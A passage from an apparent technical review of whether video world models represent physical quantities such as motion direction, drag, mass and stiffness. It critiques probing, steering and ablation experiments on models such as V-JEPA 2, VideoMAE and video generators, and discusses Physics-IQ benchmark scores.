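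Joseph and colleagues take the need for so many axes as a sign that the code for direction is high-dimensional, unlike concepts in language models, which can often be steered along a single axis. Redundancy would produce the same result, because changing one of many copies would barely move a readout that averaged over all of them. The choice of axes may also matter. The steering probes had 1,024 features but only 240 training clips, so many different probes could fit the clips, and the axes of any one probe need not be the ones that later layers respond to.

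Joseph and colleagues call steering a gold standard because it can change a model's prediction, but they measure the decoded direction instead. Even the new probe uses the same layer and the same kind of clip, and probably relies on many of the same axes. V-JEPA 2's predictor could be used to test whether steering changes the prediction. An experimenter could steer a visible ball's direction in the encoder's features, hide the later part of its path, and check whether the predictor's estimate resembles a ball on the new path or the old one. Xie and Alanwar's comparison of two possible worlds would work as the measure.

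*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, makes a stronger claim about the same encoder. It reports the first intervention-based evidence that models of this family encode motion as a "causally functional latent variable". The experiment used 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. A probe identified the direction with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent at layer 7. The motion subspace took up about 580 of the encoder's 1,024 dimensions (57 per cent). Ablating it at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions.

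Joseph and colleagues counted at most 136 dimensions for direction in the middle layers. Such counts depend on the method, so neither count measures how many numbers the network needs. The factor of 43 also depends on the size of the random control. Removing one random direction from 1,024 removes about a thousandth of any given signal on average, so removing almost any relevant subspace would have a larger effect. Removing 580 random directions would remove more than half of the signal, and an effect 43 times larger than that control's would be remarkable.

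The result also held on real footage from Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, where the ratio was 5.3, and in the larger V-JEPA 2 Huge, where it was 54. When the study transferred the subspace to other settings, the alignment score was only 0.35, but the ablation kept 99 per cent of its effect. We'd expect this if the encoder holds many copies of the direction, because two subspaces could then both work despite overlapping little. The interventions take place in the frozen encoder, which doesn't predict anything without the predictor. They therefore show that the subspace matters for reading motion out of the encoder, but not whether V-JEPA 2's predictions depend on it.

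### Steering the plausibility score

Alam steered a small version of VideoMAE along a direction for plausibility rather than motion. The direction came from the layer 5 probe, which classified IntPhys clips as possible or impossible with 70.1 per cent accuracy. He multiplied it by a coefficient α and added it to the features of every patch. With α = 5, the probe classified every test clip as impossible, and with α = −5, as possible. He concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is directly steerable.

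As in the two-feature example, the push goes along the probe's own weights, so a large enough push must drive the probe's score to either extreme, whatever the direction represents. A probe for wallpaper brightness would behave the same way. The label changed for 25 per cent of clips in one direction and 75 per cent in the other only because the probe had rated about three quarters of the clips as impossible before any steering.

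Alam also added the vector at each of the 12 layers in turn. Adding it at layers 0 to 5 changed the classifications, but adding it at layers 6 to 11 never did. The probe that measured the effect reads layer 5, and changes at later layers can't affect earlier ones, so no vector added at layers 6 to 11 could have changed the classifications in any network. The lack of effect at those layers therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physics representation is at layer 5 or earlier.

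One finding of the experiment isn't guaranteed. A vector added at layer 0 still changed the layer-5 classification of every clip that it could change, so the layers in between don't cancel it. This result is modest because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so an added vector tends to persist.

There is also little sign of a single direction for "physically impossible". Alam trained separate probes for the benchmark's three kinds of violation, and their directions were 76 to 86 degrees apart. The directions should have been closer if the probes shared an implausibility signal, but each probe used so few clips that noise alone could have separated them. VideoMAE's decoder reconstructs hidden pixels, so one could test whether steering the network changes the event it reconstructs, but Alam leaves this for future work.

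### Noise in a generator's blocks

An intervention on a video generator changes the video it produces. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues added noise to the output of one transformer block at a time:

h′ = h + α·σ(h)·ε,

where ε is random noise and σ(h) is the spread of the block's features, which keeps the disturbance in proportion to normal activity. They did this at every denoising step and compared each video with the one that the same starting noise produced without interference. For Wan-1.3B, they repeated the test on each of its 30 blocks in 180 scenes.

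The blocks most sensitive to noise were different from those where plausibility was easiest to read. In Wan-1.3B, noise did the most damage in blocks 3 to 5, but plausibility was easiest to read at block 22. CogVideoX-2B was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, and LTX-Video was more sensitive at both ends than in the middle. The researchers suggest that the generator establishes physical structure early and that later blocks put it into a form a linear probe can read.

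A simpler explanation is that noise in an early block passes through every later block, where the errors can grow. This would affect colour, texture and faces as much as physics. The intervention also disturbs all of a block's features at once, so it can't isolate any physical quantity.

A second difficulty is that, although the generator's output changed, only the researchers' plausibility probes measured whether its physics got worse. To score a generated video, the researchers ran the sampler backwards on it and applied the probes to the recovered features. The probes were trained on clean, simulated clips, so they might classify a blurred or flickering video as impossible even if every object in it moved correctly. It would help to measure picture quality on the same videos and to compare the damage with that caused by equally strong noise outside the directions the probes use.

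### Changes in a model's own predictions

*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites an experiment on learned game simulators from *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) as evidence that interventions can change a world model's predictions. One of the simulators, IRIS, turns each frame of an Atari game into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens. Linear probes on its features estimated the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85, while probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network did worse than guessing the average.

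Zhang shifted the features at layer 5 along the probes' directions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, so this experiment does test the model's own prediction. Zhang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence increased with the size of the shift, and the correlation was about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations.

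The divergence shows that the prediction changed, but not that it changed correctly. A push toward "ball further right" might have blurred the score instead. The high correlation between push size and divergence doesn't show that the change was correct either, because small pushes in any direction that affects the output produce a divergence that grows with the square of the push. For pushes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation between push size and its square is 0.96. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The divergence was also tiny for the ball, at about 0.002 for the largest push, compared with 0.033 for the paddle. The paddle's position can be read almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the larger effect was for the quantity that required the least learning. Decoding the predicted tokens into a picture would show whether the ball had moved, and by how much.

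Liu and Chen use a stricter measure and better controls, but their models receive lists of object positions and velocities instead of video. They trained three kinds of network to predict eight frames from the previous eight. After training, they removed the direction associated with contact and measured how much worse the predicted positions became during collisions. The error rose by 0.00317, compared with about 0.00135 when they removed a matched random direction. Removing the contact direction increased the error in all nine trained networks, and the average increase was larger than for any control.

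Object permanence failed the same test. Removing its direction raised the error for hidden objects by 0.00711, again in all nine networks, but removing a random direction raised it more, by about 0.00845. Without the control, permanence would have looked like the stronger of the two results.

A changed prediction may also fade after a frame or two. *Compact but Moving* (2026) describes an experiment on recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, in a simulated world of two objects. The researchers chose a new velocity, made a single change to the hidden state to produce it, and let the network continue on its own. The change redirected the network's predictions for the next 12 steps. It needed only four dimensions of the hidden state, though a different four for each trained network. Velocity can therefore be controlled through a few dimensions, at least in a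 small model of a simple world. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the network's whole state has only four dimensions.

### Steering robots past a shifted camera

*World action models* are video generators adapted to control robots. They predict both future video and the robot's next movements, so changing their internal activity can change what the robot does. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on simulated tasks, such as putting objects in a basket. The tests shifted the camera, moved the robot's gripper from its usual starting position, or added noise to the image.

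They ran each model on pairs of normal and disturbed inputs, subtracted one set of activity from the other, and averaged the differences to get a steering direction. The simple method adds this direction at a fixed strength. The feedback method measures how far the current activity is from its target along the direction and calculates a correction that balances the remaining error against the size of the push. These are the average success rates in per cent:

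| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed push | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
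| LingBot-VA | Noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The gains for image noise in the first two models are far too large to be chance. Most of the others are uncertain, since each average has a standard error of about four or five points. Hong and colleagues also found that steering helped most where a linear classifier could separate normal from disturbed activity within three dimensions. In LingBot-VA, the classifier mostly couldn't separate them, and steering helped little. How well a classifier separates the activity can therefore help predict where an intervention will work, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

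The effect appears in the robot's actions, but image noise and camera angle do not govern how objects move, so steering in those cases removes the influence of a nuisance. The gripper's position is a physical quantity, and steering pushes the activity toward what it would be if the gripper had started in its usual place. If the direction encoded only the gripper's true position, and the model used it to plan a reach, this false information should have made the robot miss. Instead, success rose slightly, so the direction may have more to do with how unfamiliar the scene is than with where the gripper is.

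### Making a ball roll the other way

Kneifl and colleagues performed the clearest intervention on motion in video generators, steering the direction of a rolling ball in three diffusion models. They chose left versus right because it was the simplest target for which they could find a usable steering direction. They started with random seeds that normally produced a ball rolling left, then rotated each token's features part of the way toward the probe's direction for "right", only during the earliest, noisiest phase of generation. The seed stayed fixed, so any ball that rolled right did so because of the intervention.

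Steering made balls reverse in all three models, as intended. The reversal appears in the generated motion, so no probe is needed to interpret the result. This is better evidence than any of the experiments on V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE that a video model uses what a probe has found.

It is less clear what the generators use. The steering direction has a separate vector for every token, and each token represents a particular place and moment in the video. Steering all the tokens could therefore place a ball on the left in early frames and on the right in later ones. The generator would fill in this layout without using a velocity, much as Stable Diffusion drew an object where the edited outline was.

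Two changes to the experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Experimenters could start the ball in a position absent from the probe's training clips. A generator that uses direction of motion should make the ball roll right from there, whereas one that follows a sketched layout should move it toward the old path. Experimenters could also steer speed by different amounts. If the generator uses a velocity, a change that doubles the probe's reading should make the ball travel twice as far in the same number of frames.

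## Why the training target decides which quantities are represented

Training changes a video model only to reduce its prediction error, so whether the model comes to represent a ball's speed or drag depends on how much that quantity improves its predictions. That depends on what the model has to predict and how far ahead.

### The best prediction is an average

Suppose the information available to a model narrows a ball's next position to 2 or 6, with equal chances. The best prediction under squared error is the average, 4, which gives a squared error of 4 in either case. Predicting 2 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, or 8 on average. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome given the available information.

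Knowing a further quantity θ lowers the error only if it shifts this average. The most it can save is

gain = E[(average outcome given h and θ − average outcome given h)²],

where h is what the model already knows and E is the average over all cases. If θ reveals whether the ball will be at 2 or at 6, the gain is 4 and the error falls to zero. But θ might reveal only how uncertain the outcome is, so that the ball ends at 3 or 5 for one value of θ and at 1 or 7 for the other. The average is 4 for both values, so the gain is zero and nothing in the loss favours representing θ.

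V-JEPA is trained to minimise absolute error. Bardes and colleagues show that the best prediction is then the median outcome, so the same argument applies with the median in place of the average. The argument is weaker for models that generate video. A next-token model also lowers its loss by learning how spread out the outcomes are. A diffusion model estimates an average at each noise level, but together these averages determine the full distribution of possible videos.

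### Drag after one step and after sixteen

An object that glides against a drag γ slows down as v·e^(−γt), where v is its starting speed. In time t it travels

d = (v/γ)·(1 − e^(−γt)).

An object with a starting speed of 0.6 travels 0.0296 in a step of 0.05 seconds if its drag coefficient γ is 0.5, and 0.0272 if γ is 4. After 16 steps, the distances are about 0.40 and 0.14. If the two drags are equally likely, a model that can't tell them apart minimizes its expected squared error by predicting the midpoint. The error is then the square of half the gap, which is 0.0000015 after one step and 0.016 after 16, about ten thousand times as much. Representing drag therefore barely reduces the error of next-frame prediction, but it greatly reduces the error of long-range prediction.

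### Touch as an input and touch as a target

*What Can Latent World Models Know?*, by Tan, Xu and colleagues, uses this argument to explain results from PokeWorld, a simulated environment in which a finger pushes one object around a flat arena. The example takes its drag range and time step from PokeWorld. In every episode the simulator draws a new mass, drag and contact stiffness, none of which changes how the object looks, so a model can't infer mass from appearance as it could in Physics 101. Drag can be seen in how quickly the object slows as it glides freely, and mass in how much a push changes its velocity. Stiffness hardly affects the motion and shows up mainly in the force on the finger, which has a higher and shorter peak when the object is hard.

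At each step the simulator records a greyscale picture, the finger's position and velocity, and touch, measured as statistics of the contact force. To find out how much these recordings reveal, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to estimate each quantity from 16 steps of raw data, with the true values as labels. If this network scores high on a quantity but a probe on a world model's features scores low, the probe's low score can't be due to missing sensor data.

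They then trained world models of about five million parameters that differed only in which recordings they received and which they had to predict. Every model predicted its own encoder's features 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The table gives the R² of linear probes on the predictor's features, for stretches that include contact (mass and stiffness are on a logarithmic scale):

| Inputs | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
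|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Features | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Video, finger, touch | Features | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Video | Features, finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Video | Features, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Video, finger, touch | Features, finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Yardstick: video, finger, touch | The three quantities | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness was readable only in models that had to predict touch. The model that received touch without predicting it scored at chance, so training had made stiffness harder to read than it was in the same raw recordings, where a linear regression reached an R² of 0.20. How well stiffness could be read also depended on how much touch counted in the loss. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact frames from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

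The cleanest comparison is between the two video-only models that received identical inputs but differed in whether they predicted touch. The score for stiffness was 0.43 in the model that predicted touch and −0.03 in the one that did not, so the video and the finger's commands together must contain information about stiffness. The yardstick for video alone also scored −0.03, but that network received only the object's track. The pictures also show how far the finger sinks into the object, which the world model may have used. A low yardstick score therefore doesn't prove that the recordings lack information about a quantity.

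Drag scores stayed low in every model, including those that predicted 16 steps ahead. The drag example assumed a free glide, but during contact the finger's push affects the object's future far more than drag does. The yardstick reaches only 0.41 during contact, compared with 0.99 on free glides from the pictures alone. Changing the target from features to pixels didn't help either, at least in single training runs. The video-only pixel model scored 0.08 for drag and −0.01 for stiffness.

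### Longer horizons

Velocity also has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on later ones. Tan and colleagues compared video-only models that predicted one step ahead with models that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. With the longer horizons, the R² rose from 0.30 to 0.64 for velocity and from 0.85 to 0.99 for position. Predicting several horizons also adds terms to the loss, so as a control they trained a model with three separate one-step predictions of the same total weight. Its R² for velocity was only 0.39, so most of the gain came from the longer horizons. The choice of which parts of a video to hide during training may matter in a similar way, as it did for how long V-JEPA 2's predictor kept track of a hidden ball.

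### The same pattern on real robots

A replication on real robot recordings tested contact force instead of hidden properties, because nobody had measured the objects' mass or stiffness. Tan and colleagues trained models on 2,947 episodes from one robot arm and tested them on 12 tasks that were not in the training data. A probe read the current force with an R² of 0.88 when the model both received and predicted force, but the R² was −0.16 when the model received force and predicted only features.

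An untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91 for the current force, so the right target only prevented the loss of information that was there from the start. For the force 0.4 seconds later, training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.47. The replication also tested a model that received only video and had to predict force. It scored −0.21, so a target can't make a quantity readable if the model can't compute it from its inputs.

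### When the encoder supplies its own target

The argument about averages doesn't explain one of the PokeWorld results. In models that predicted only the next frame, a stronger version of the penalty that keeps features varied reduced the R² for the object's position to 0.05. Position has a large effect on the next frame, so a model should gain a lot by representing it.

The argument depends on a fixed target, such as pixels or touch. In these models the target is the next frame's features, produced by an encoder that changes during training. If the encoder drops the object from its features, the predictor no longer has to predict the object, and the error can fall. The penalty on features that are all alike prevents the encoder from dropping everything, but it doesn't determine what the encoder keeps.

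Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *MotionJEPA* with a simulated game of Pong. They trained LeWorldModel, the small action-conditioned model from the surprise tests, with its default settings. Probes read the slowly changing scoreboard almost perfectly, but for the ball and the bats they did no better than guessing the average. The same kind of probe had read the ball with an R² of 0.86 in an untrained network, so training had removed that information. A variant that also had to infer the player's action from successive frames kept information about the bats, which the player controls, but lost it for the ball and the scoreboard.

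Tuning the settings recovered most of the information about the ball in Pong, but some objects in two more complex games remained unreadable. Karmann and colleagues instead added a target, the features of the difference between successive frames. This difference removes still objects such as the scoreboard but keeps the moving ball. Probes then read all three parts of the Pong screen with an R² above 0.99. *LeWorldModel*'s training can fail in the same way in robot scenes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that an encoder can discard both the pusher and the objects and still satisfy the prediction objective. Training the model to infer actions fixed this.

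The large V-JEPA models use targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder instead of this penalty, so the result may not apply directly to them. But their targets are also learned features, and a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that those features include the ball.

### What the identifiability theorems prove

Mathematicians call a variable *identifiable* if every solution that minimises the training loss must recover it. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove such a result for LeJEPA, a method that makes the features of successive views as similar as possible while keeping their distribution Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction. They assume that the world has several independent Gaussian variables, each of which changes from one view to the next by

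z′ = ρ·z + √(1 − ρ²)·noise,

with ρ between 0 and 1. An unknown process turns these variables into images. The theorem states that, at the minimum of the loss, the features are a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

The proof rests on how quickly different functions of a variable change. Between successive views, a feature that is linear in the variables has a correlation of ρ, a purely quadratic feature ρ², and a purely cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Adding any nonlinear component to a feature therefore makes successive views less similar and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. They checked the proofs by computer, taking some standard results as given.

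After a rotation, a linear probe can still read the same variables, but a single feature may mix several of them. If the variables are position p and brightness b, the features may be (p + b)/√2 and (p − b)/√2. A probe recovers position exactly by adding the two features and dividing by √2, but neither feature is position. The theorem therefore guarantees that a linear probe can decode the variables, but not that the model represents them separately, as a physics engine does. *DSReg* (2026) pursues the stronger goal of recovering each variable individually.

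A rolling ball violates the theorem's assumption that each variable evolves independently of the others, because its next position depends on its velocity. An encoder that receives one picture at a time also can't recover velocity. Klindt and colleagues tested a milder violation with a simulated two-joint arm. When the joint angles were drawn as the theorem requires, linear probes recovered them with an R² of 0.95. With recordings of the arm pursuing goals, the result depended on the time between the paired frames. When the frames were one step apart, R² was 0.71 for one joint and about zero for the other, but it rose to about 0.8 for both at eight steps.

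*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to models that receive actions. The variables are still Gaussian but can influence one another, so velocity could change position. The features again match the true variables up to a rotation if two conditions hold, one on how predictable the variables are and one on how much the actions vary.

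A variable's predictability is the share of its variation that the current state and action predict. The theorem requires the smallest share to be greater than the square of the largest. Suppose the shares are 0.98 for a scoreboard and 0.90 for a ball. Since 0.98² is about 0.96, a curved function of the scoreboard may be more predictable than the ball, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the representation will include the ball. This could be what happened in Pong, if the model found the ball harder to predict.

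The actions also have to vary in every direction for a given state. If a robot always makes nearly the same push in the same situation, the model can predict the robot's recordings accurately and still be badly wrong about a different push.

### Three speeds at every position

A theorem about physical constants comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*. Their encoder turns each frame into a single number, and training adjusts the encoder and two constants together until the numbers obey the equation of a damped pendulum or spring,

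z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0,

where γ₁ is the damping and γ₀ sets the speed of oscillation. The danger is that the encoder finds a distorted coordinate in which the wrong constants fit perfectly. A gliding object, for which γ₀ is zero, is an example. Its distance from the point where it will stop shrinks as e^(−γt). The square of that distance shrinks as e^(−2γt), so an encoder that outputs the square satisfies the equation exactly with twice the true drag.

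Wang and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the video shows the object passing each position in some interval at three different speeds. Let the encoder output f(z), and let η₁ and η₀ be the constants it has learned. Putting f(z) into the learned equation and using the true one for z″ gives

f″·v² + (η₁ − γ₁)·f′·v + (η₀·f − γ₀·z·f′) = 0,

where v is the object's speed at position z, with a minus sign when it moves backwards. At a fixed position this is a quadratic equation in v, and a quadratic with three different solutions must have coefficients that are all zero. So f″ = 0, which means that the encoder's coordinate is a straight-line function of the true one, and both learned constants are correct.

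A pendulum that loses energy passes the same position more slowly on each swing, so one sufficiently long clip is enough. A heavily damped pendulum returns to rest without swinging and passes each position at most twice, so the guarantee requires three clips that start differently. In a simulation with the constants γ₀ and γ₁ both equal to 4, three suitably varied clips gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three clips without the required variety gave 2.35 and 2.76. In real videos of pendulums 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 metres long, the method estimated lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 metres.

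The researchers supplied the form of the equation, and the theorem covers only one moving variable. A general video model has no such equation in its loss, so the theorem doesn't show that it will learn these constants. If the videos aren't varied enough, though, even an equation that fits them perfectly may have the wrong constants, according to the theorem.

### The slope ratio

Readable features still leave open whether a model's forecasts depend on the quantity. Tan and colleagues measure this in PokeWorld with a *slope ratio*:

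S = (change in the forecast per unit of the quantity) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the quantity).

S is the change in the forecast divided by the change in the true outcome when a hidden quantity such as drag varies. Both changes are estimated by regression, holding the starting state and the other hidden quantities fixed. If each unit of drag shortens the true glide by 0.06 and the forecast glide by 0.03, S is 0.5. S is 0 if the forecast ignores drag, 1 if it responds to drag as the true glide does, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction. This test varies the simulated world, whereas steering changes the model's features.

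The model that both received and predicted all the recordings had a ratio of 1.04 for drag on free glides. Its forecasts were somewhat too short overall, but they shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate. A linear probe for drag on the same features scored well below the benchmark of 0.99.

These results are compatible because the forecast requires a distance, not γ itself. An object with speed 0.6 and γ = 1 and an object with speed 0.3 and γ = 2 both slow down by 0.6 per second. A linear probe can't recover drag from features that encode this slowing, because it can't divide by speed. But the predicted distance must be linearly readable in this model, because the model's 16-step forecast is a weighted sum of the predictor's features plus a term for the actions, and the researchers extracted the object's position from that forecast with a linear probe. CALIPER's regression may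 have relied on the distance slid in the same way.

Tan and colleagues found the reverse in another model, which they gave additional targets chosen to make the hidden quantities easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ. A linear probe could then read drag almost perfectly on free glides, yet the model's forecast glides became longer as drag increased. This model also received the object's position and velocity and had a more complex forecasting network than the first, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the extra targets. The result does show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that a model uses the quantity correctly.

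A more controlled comparison uses three models that all receive the object's position and velocity:

| Quantity | Measure | No extra targets | Extra targets | True values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass | Slope ratio, effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | Probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness | Slope ratio, effect of a push | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
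| Drag | Probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag | Slope ratio, after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made drag much easier to read out but barely changed the forecasts. Even the forecasts of the model that received the true drag as an input reflected only about half of drag's effect. The drag test begins at the end of a push, when the model has had little chance to observe a glide. Stiffness had the highest ratios. This fits the argument about averages, because the models forecast peak force in that test, and peak force was one of their training targets.

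Tan and colleagues also froze the predictors and trained new forecasting networks for the push test. Networks trained to predict future features had a relative error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, where predicting no effect would score 1. Training them on the effect itself reduced the error to 0.19. Tan and colleagues conclude that the forecasting network's objective limits accuracy more than the content of the features does. However, with features from the model that had no extra targets, the error was also 0.19 but the slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for features from the model that had them. The new objective improved the forecasts with both sets of features, but the forecasts depended on mass only when the features already contained it.

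### Adding the physical state as a target

If a model trained on prediction leaves out a quantity that a robot needs, one remedy is to train it to output that quantity as well. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEPA-x* on simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and inserting plugs. They compared LeWorldModel with a version also trained to output the objects' positions and orientations, and with their own method, which adds a separate encoder for the physical state during training. Their model has to predict the future features of both the images and the physical state from either one.

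To measure how predictable the features were, they froze each image encoder, trained a new predictor on it, and divided its error by the error of assuming that nothing changes. They call this ratio drift:

| Model | Object position, R² | Drift | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6 |
| Images, must report the state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7 |
| Images and state predict each other | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2 |

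Training the model to output the state made position slightly easier to read from it, but improved neither the forecasts nor the robot's success rate. Both improved when the model was trained to predict across images and state, though the readout of position did not change. When Wen and colleagues paired each video with the physical record of a different episode, the robot's success rate fell to 3.6 per cent, so the gain depends on correct physical information and not just on having a second target.

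They conclude that making physical variables decodable does not replace shaping how the features change over time. The main comparison tests this only weakly because position was already almost perfectly decodable. In a separate block-moving task, where position was less decodable to begin with, reporting the state raised the R² for position from 0.879 to 0.983. Drift fell from 0.507 to 0.393, and success rose from 64.9 to 70.2 per cent. The cross-predicting model had nearly the same R² (0.982), but its drift was lower (0.269) and its success rate was higher (78.7 per cent).

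A state target may help most when prediction alone leaves out a physical quantity. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that LeWorldModel's features had a correlation of at most 0.11 with a robot gripper's rotation. When they added targets for the robot's own state and for changes in its joint angles, the correlation rose to 0.98, and planning and learned control also improved.

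## Generated videos of real scenes, changed scenes and collisions

The researchers who tested forecasts in PokeWorld knew the drag because they had set it. Nobody knows the exact friction of a tabletop in ordinary footage, but a researcher can still film an event, give a generator the beginning, and compare the generated video with what really happened. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) did this with 66 scenes in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, using a benchmark called Physics-IQ. By Internò and colleagues' count, 38 of the scenes are about solid objects, 15 about fluids, 8 about light, 3 about heat and 2 about magnets, so the overall score depends mostly on solids and fluids.

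Some scenes are deliberately unusual. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of toppling dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay up. Three fixed cameras recorded each scene twice, for eight seconds each time. The generator receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a text description, and has to produce the remaining five.

### How Physics-IQ scores a video

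A program marks the places where the picture changes from frame to frame in both the real and the generated video. It then divides the area that moves in both by the area that moves in either. One version of this overlap ignores time, another compares the videos frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much movement each place has. A fourth measure is the squared difference between corresponding pixels in the two videos.

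Suppose a real ball crosses ten squares, one per frame. The generated ball takes the same path at the same speed but starts one frame late, so it gets only as far as the ninth square. The overlap is 9/10 = 0.9 if time is ignored, but 0 if it is measured frame by frame, because the two balls are never in the same square at the same time.

Real events don't repeat exactly, so two recordings of the same scene had an average overlap of 0.68 when timing was ignored and 0.54 when they were compared frame by frame. A Physics-IQ score of 100 means that a model's videos match the first recordings as well as the second recordings do. In January 2025, the best of eight models scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0.

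Motamed and colleagues also measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same scene and asking which was generated. Gemini identified Sora's videos only 55.6 per cent of the time, close to guessing, although Sora had the lowest physics score. Across the eight models, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated.

With only eight models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Sora also scored low partly because its videos often cut to a new shot, which changes most of the picture but isn't a physics error. The results support the weaker conclusion that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In one scene, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In Runway Gen 3's version, a candle appears and catches fire, yet every frame looks convincing.

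### Scores in 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 clips used for testing. They found unclear or incorrect descriptions for 69 and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement, and changed the formula so that every clip and every measure counts equally. These are the scores of six generators that start from a single frame:

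| Generator | Original benchmark | Verified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, partly because it had gained the most from movement unrelated to the experiments. Sora 2 gained the most from the new descriptions, which reduced unwanted camera movement.

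In October 2025, soon after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the same descriptions and formula that gave 12.7 in the later runs. Camera movement seems to explain part of the drop, because a moving camera makes the whole picture count as moving. The 30-point drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Sora 2 got worse at physics.

Newer generators do better on the verified benchmark. In July 2026, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4 for LingBot-Video and 39.5 for Cosmos 3. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported 45.5 for its own model, the highest of 17 in a comparison from mid-September, but still less than half the score of a second recording.

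The text prompt also affects these scores. In *StrucPhysVideo*, Wan 2.2 and LingBot-Video both scored higher with captions that focus on the physics than with their usual prompts. These captions may give the generator information that it would otherwise have to infer from the picture.

### Choosing videos by V-JEPA 2's surprise

V-JEPA 2's surprise can help a generator score higher. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, had the generator MAGI-1 produce 16 videos from the same beginning and kept the one with the lowest surprise. For each stretch of video, they calculated

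surprise = 1 − cos(predicted features, actual features),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional. They also used *guidance*, which adjusts the video during denoising in the direction that lowers the surprise. Together, the two methods raised MAGI-1's score on the original Physics-IQ from 56.3 to 62.6 when it received three seconds of video, and from 30.2 to 36.9 when it received one frame. The entry won a Physics-IQ competition in 2025.

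Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the two methods separately and together in a fuller study, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*. With three seconds of video, selection alone raised MAGI-1's score from 55.2 to 60.3, guidance alone gave 55.0, and the combination gave 62.0. They suggest guidance is unreliable early in denoising because the estimated video is still blurred.

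They also tried selecting by VideoMAE's pixel error and by the judgement of Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts video:

| Generator | Input | No selection | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | one frame | 27.8 | 32.9 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
| MAGI-1 | one frame | 29.8 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | one frame | 38.3 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 38.5 |
| Sora 2 | one frame | 42.3 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
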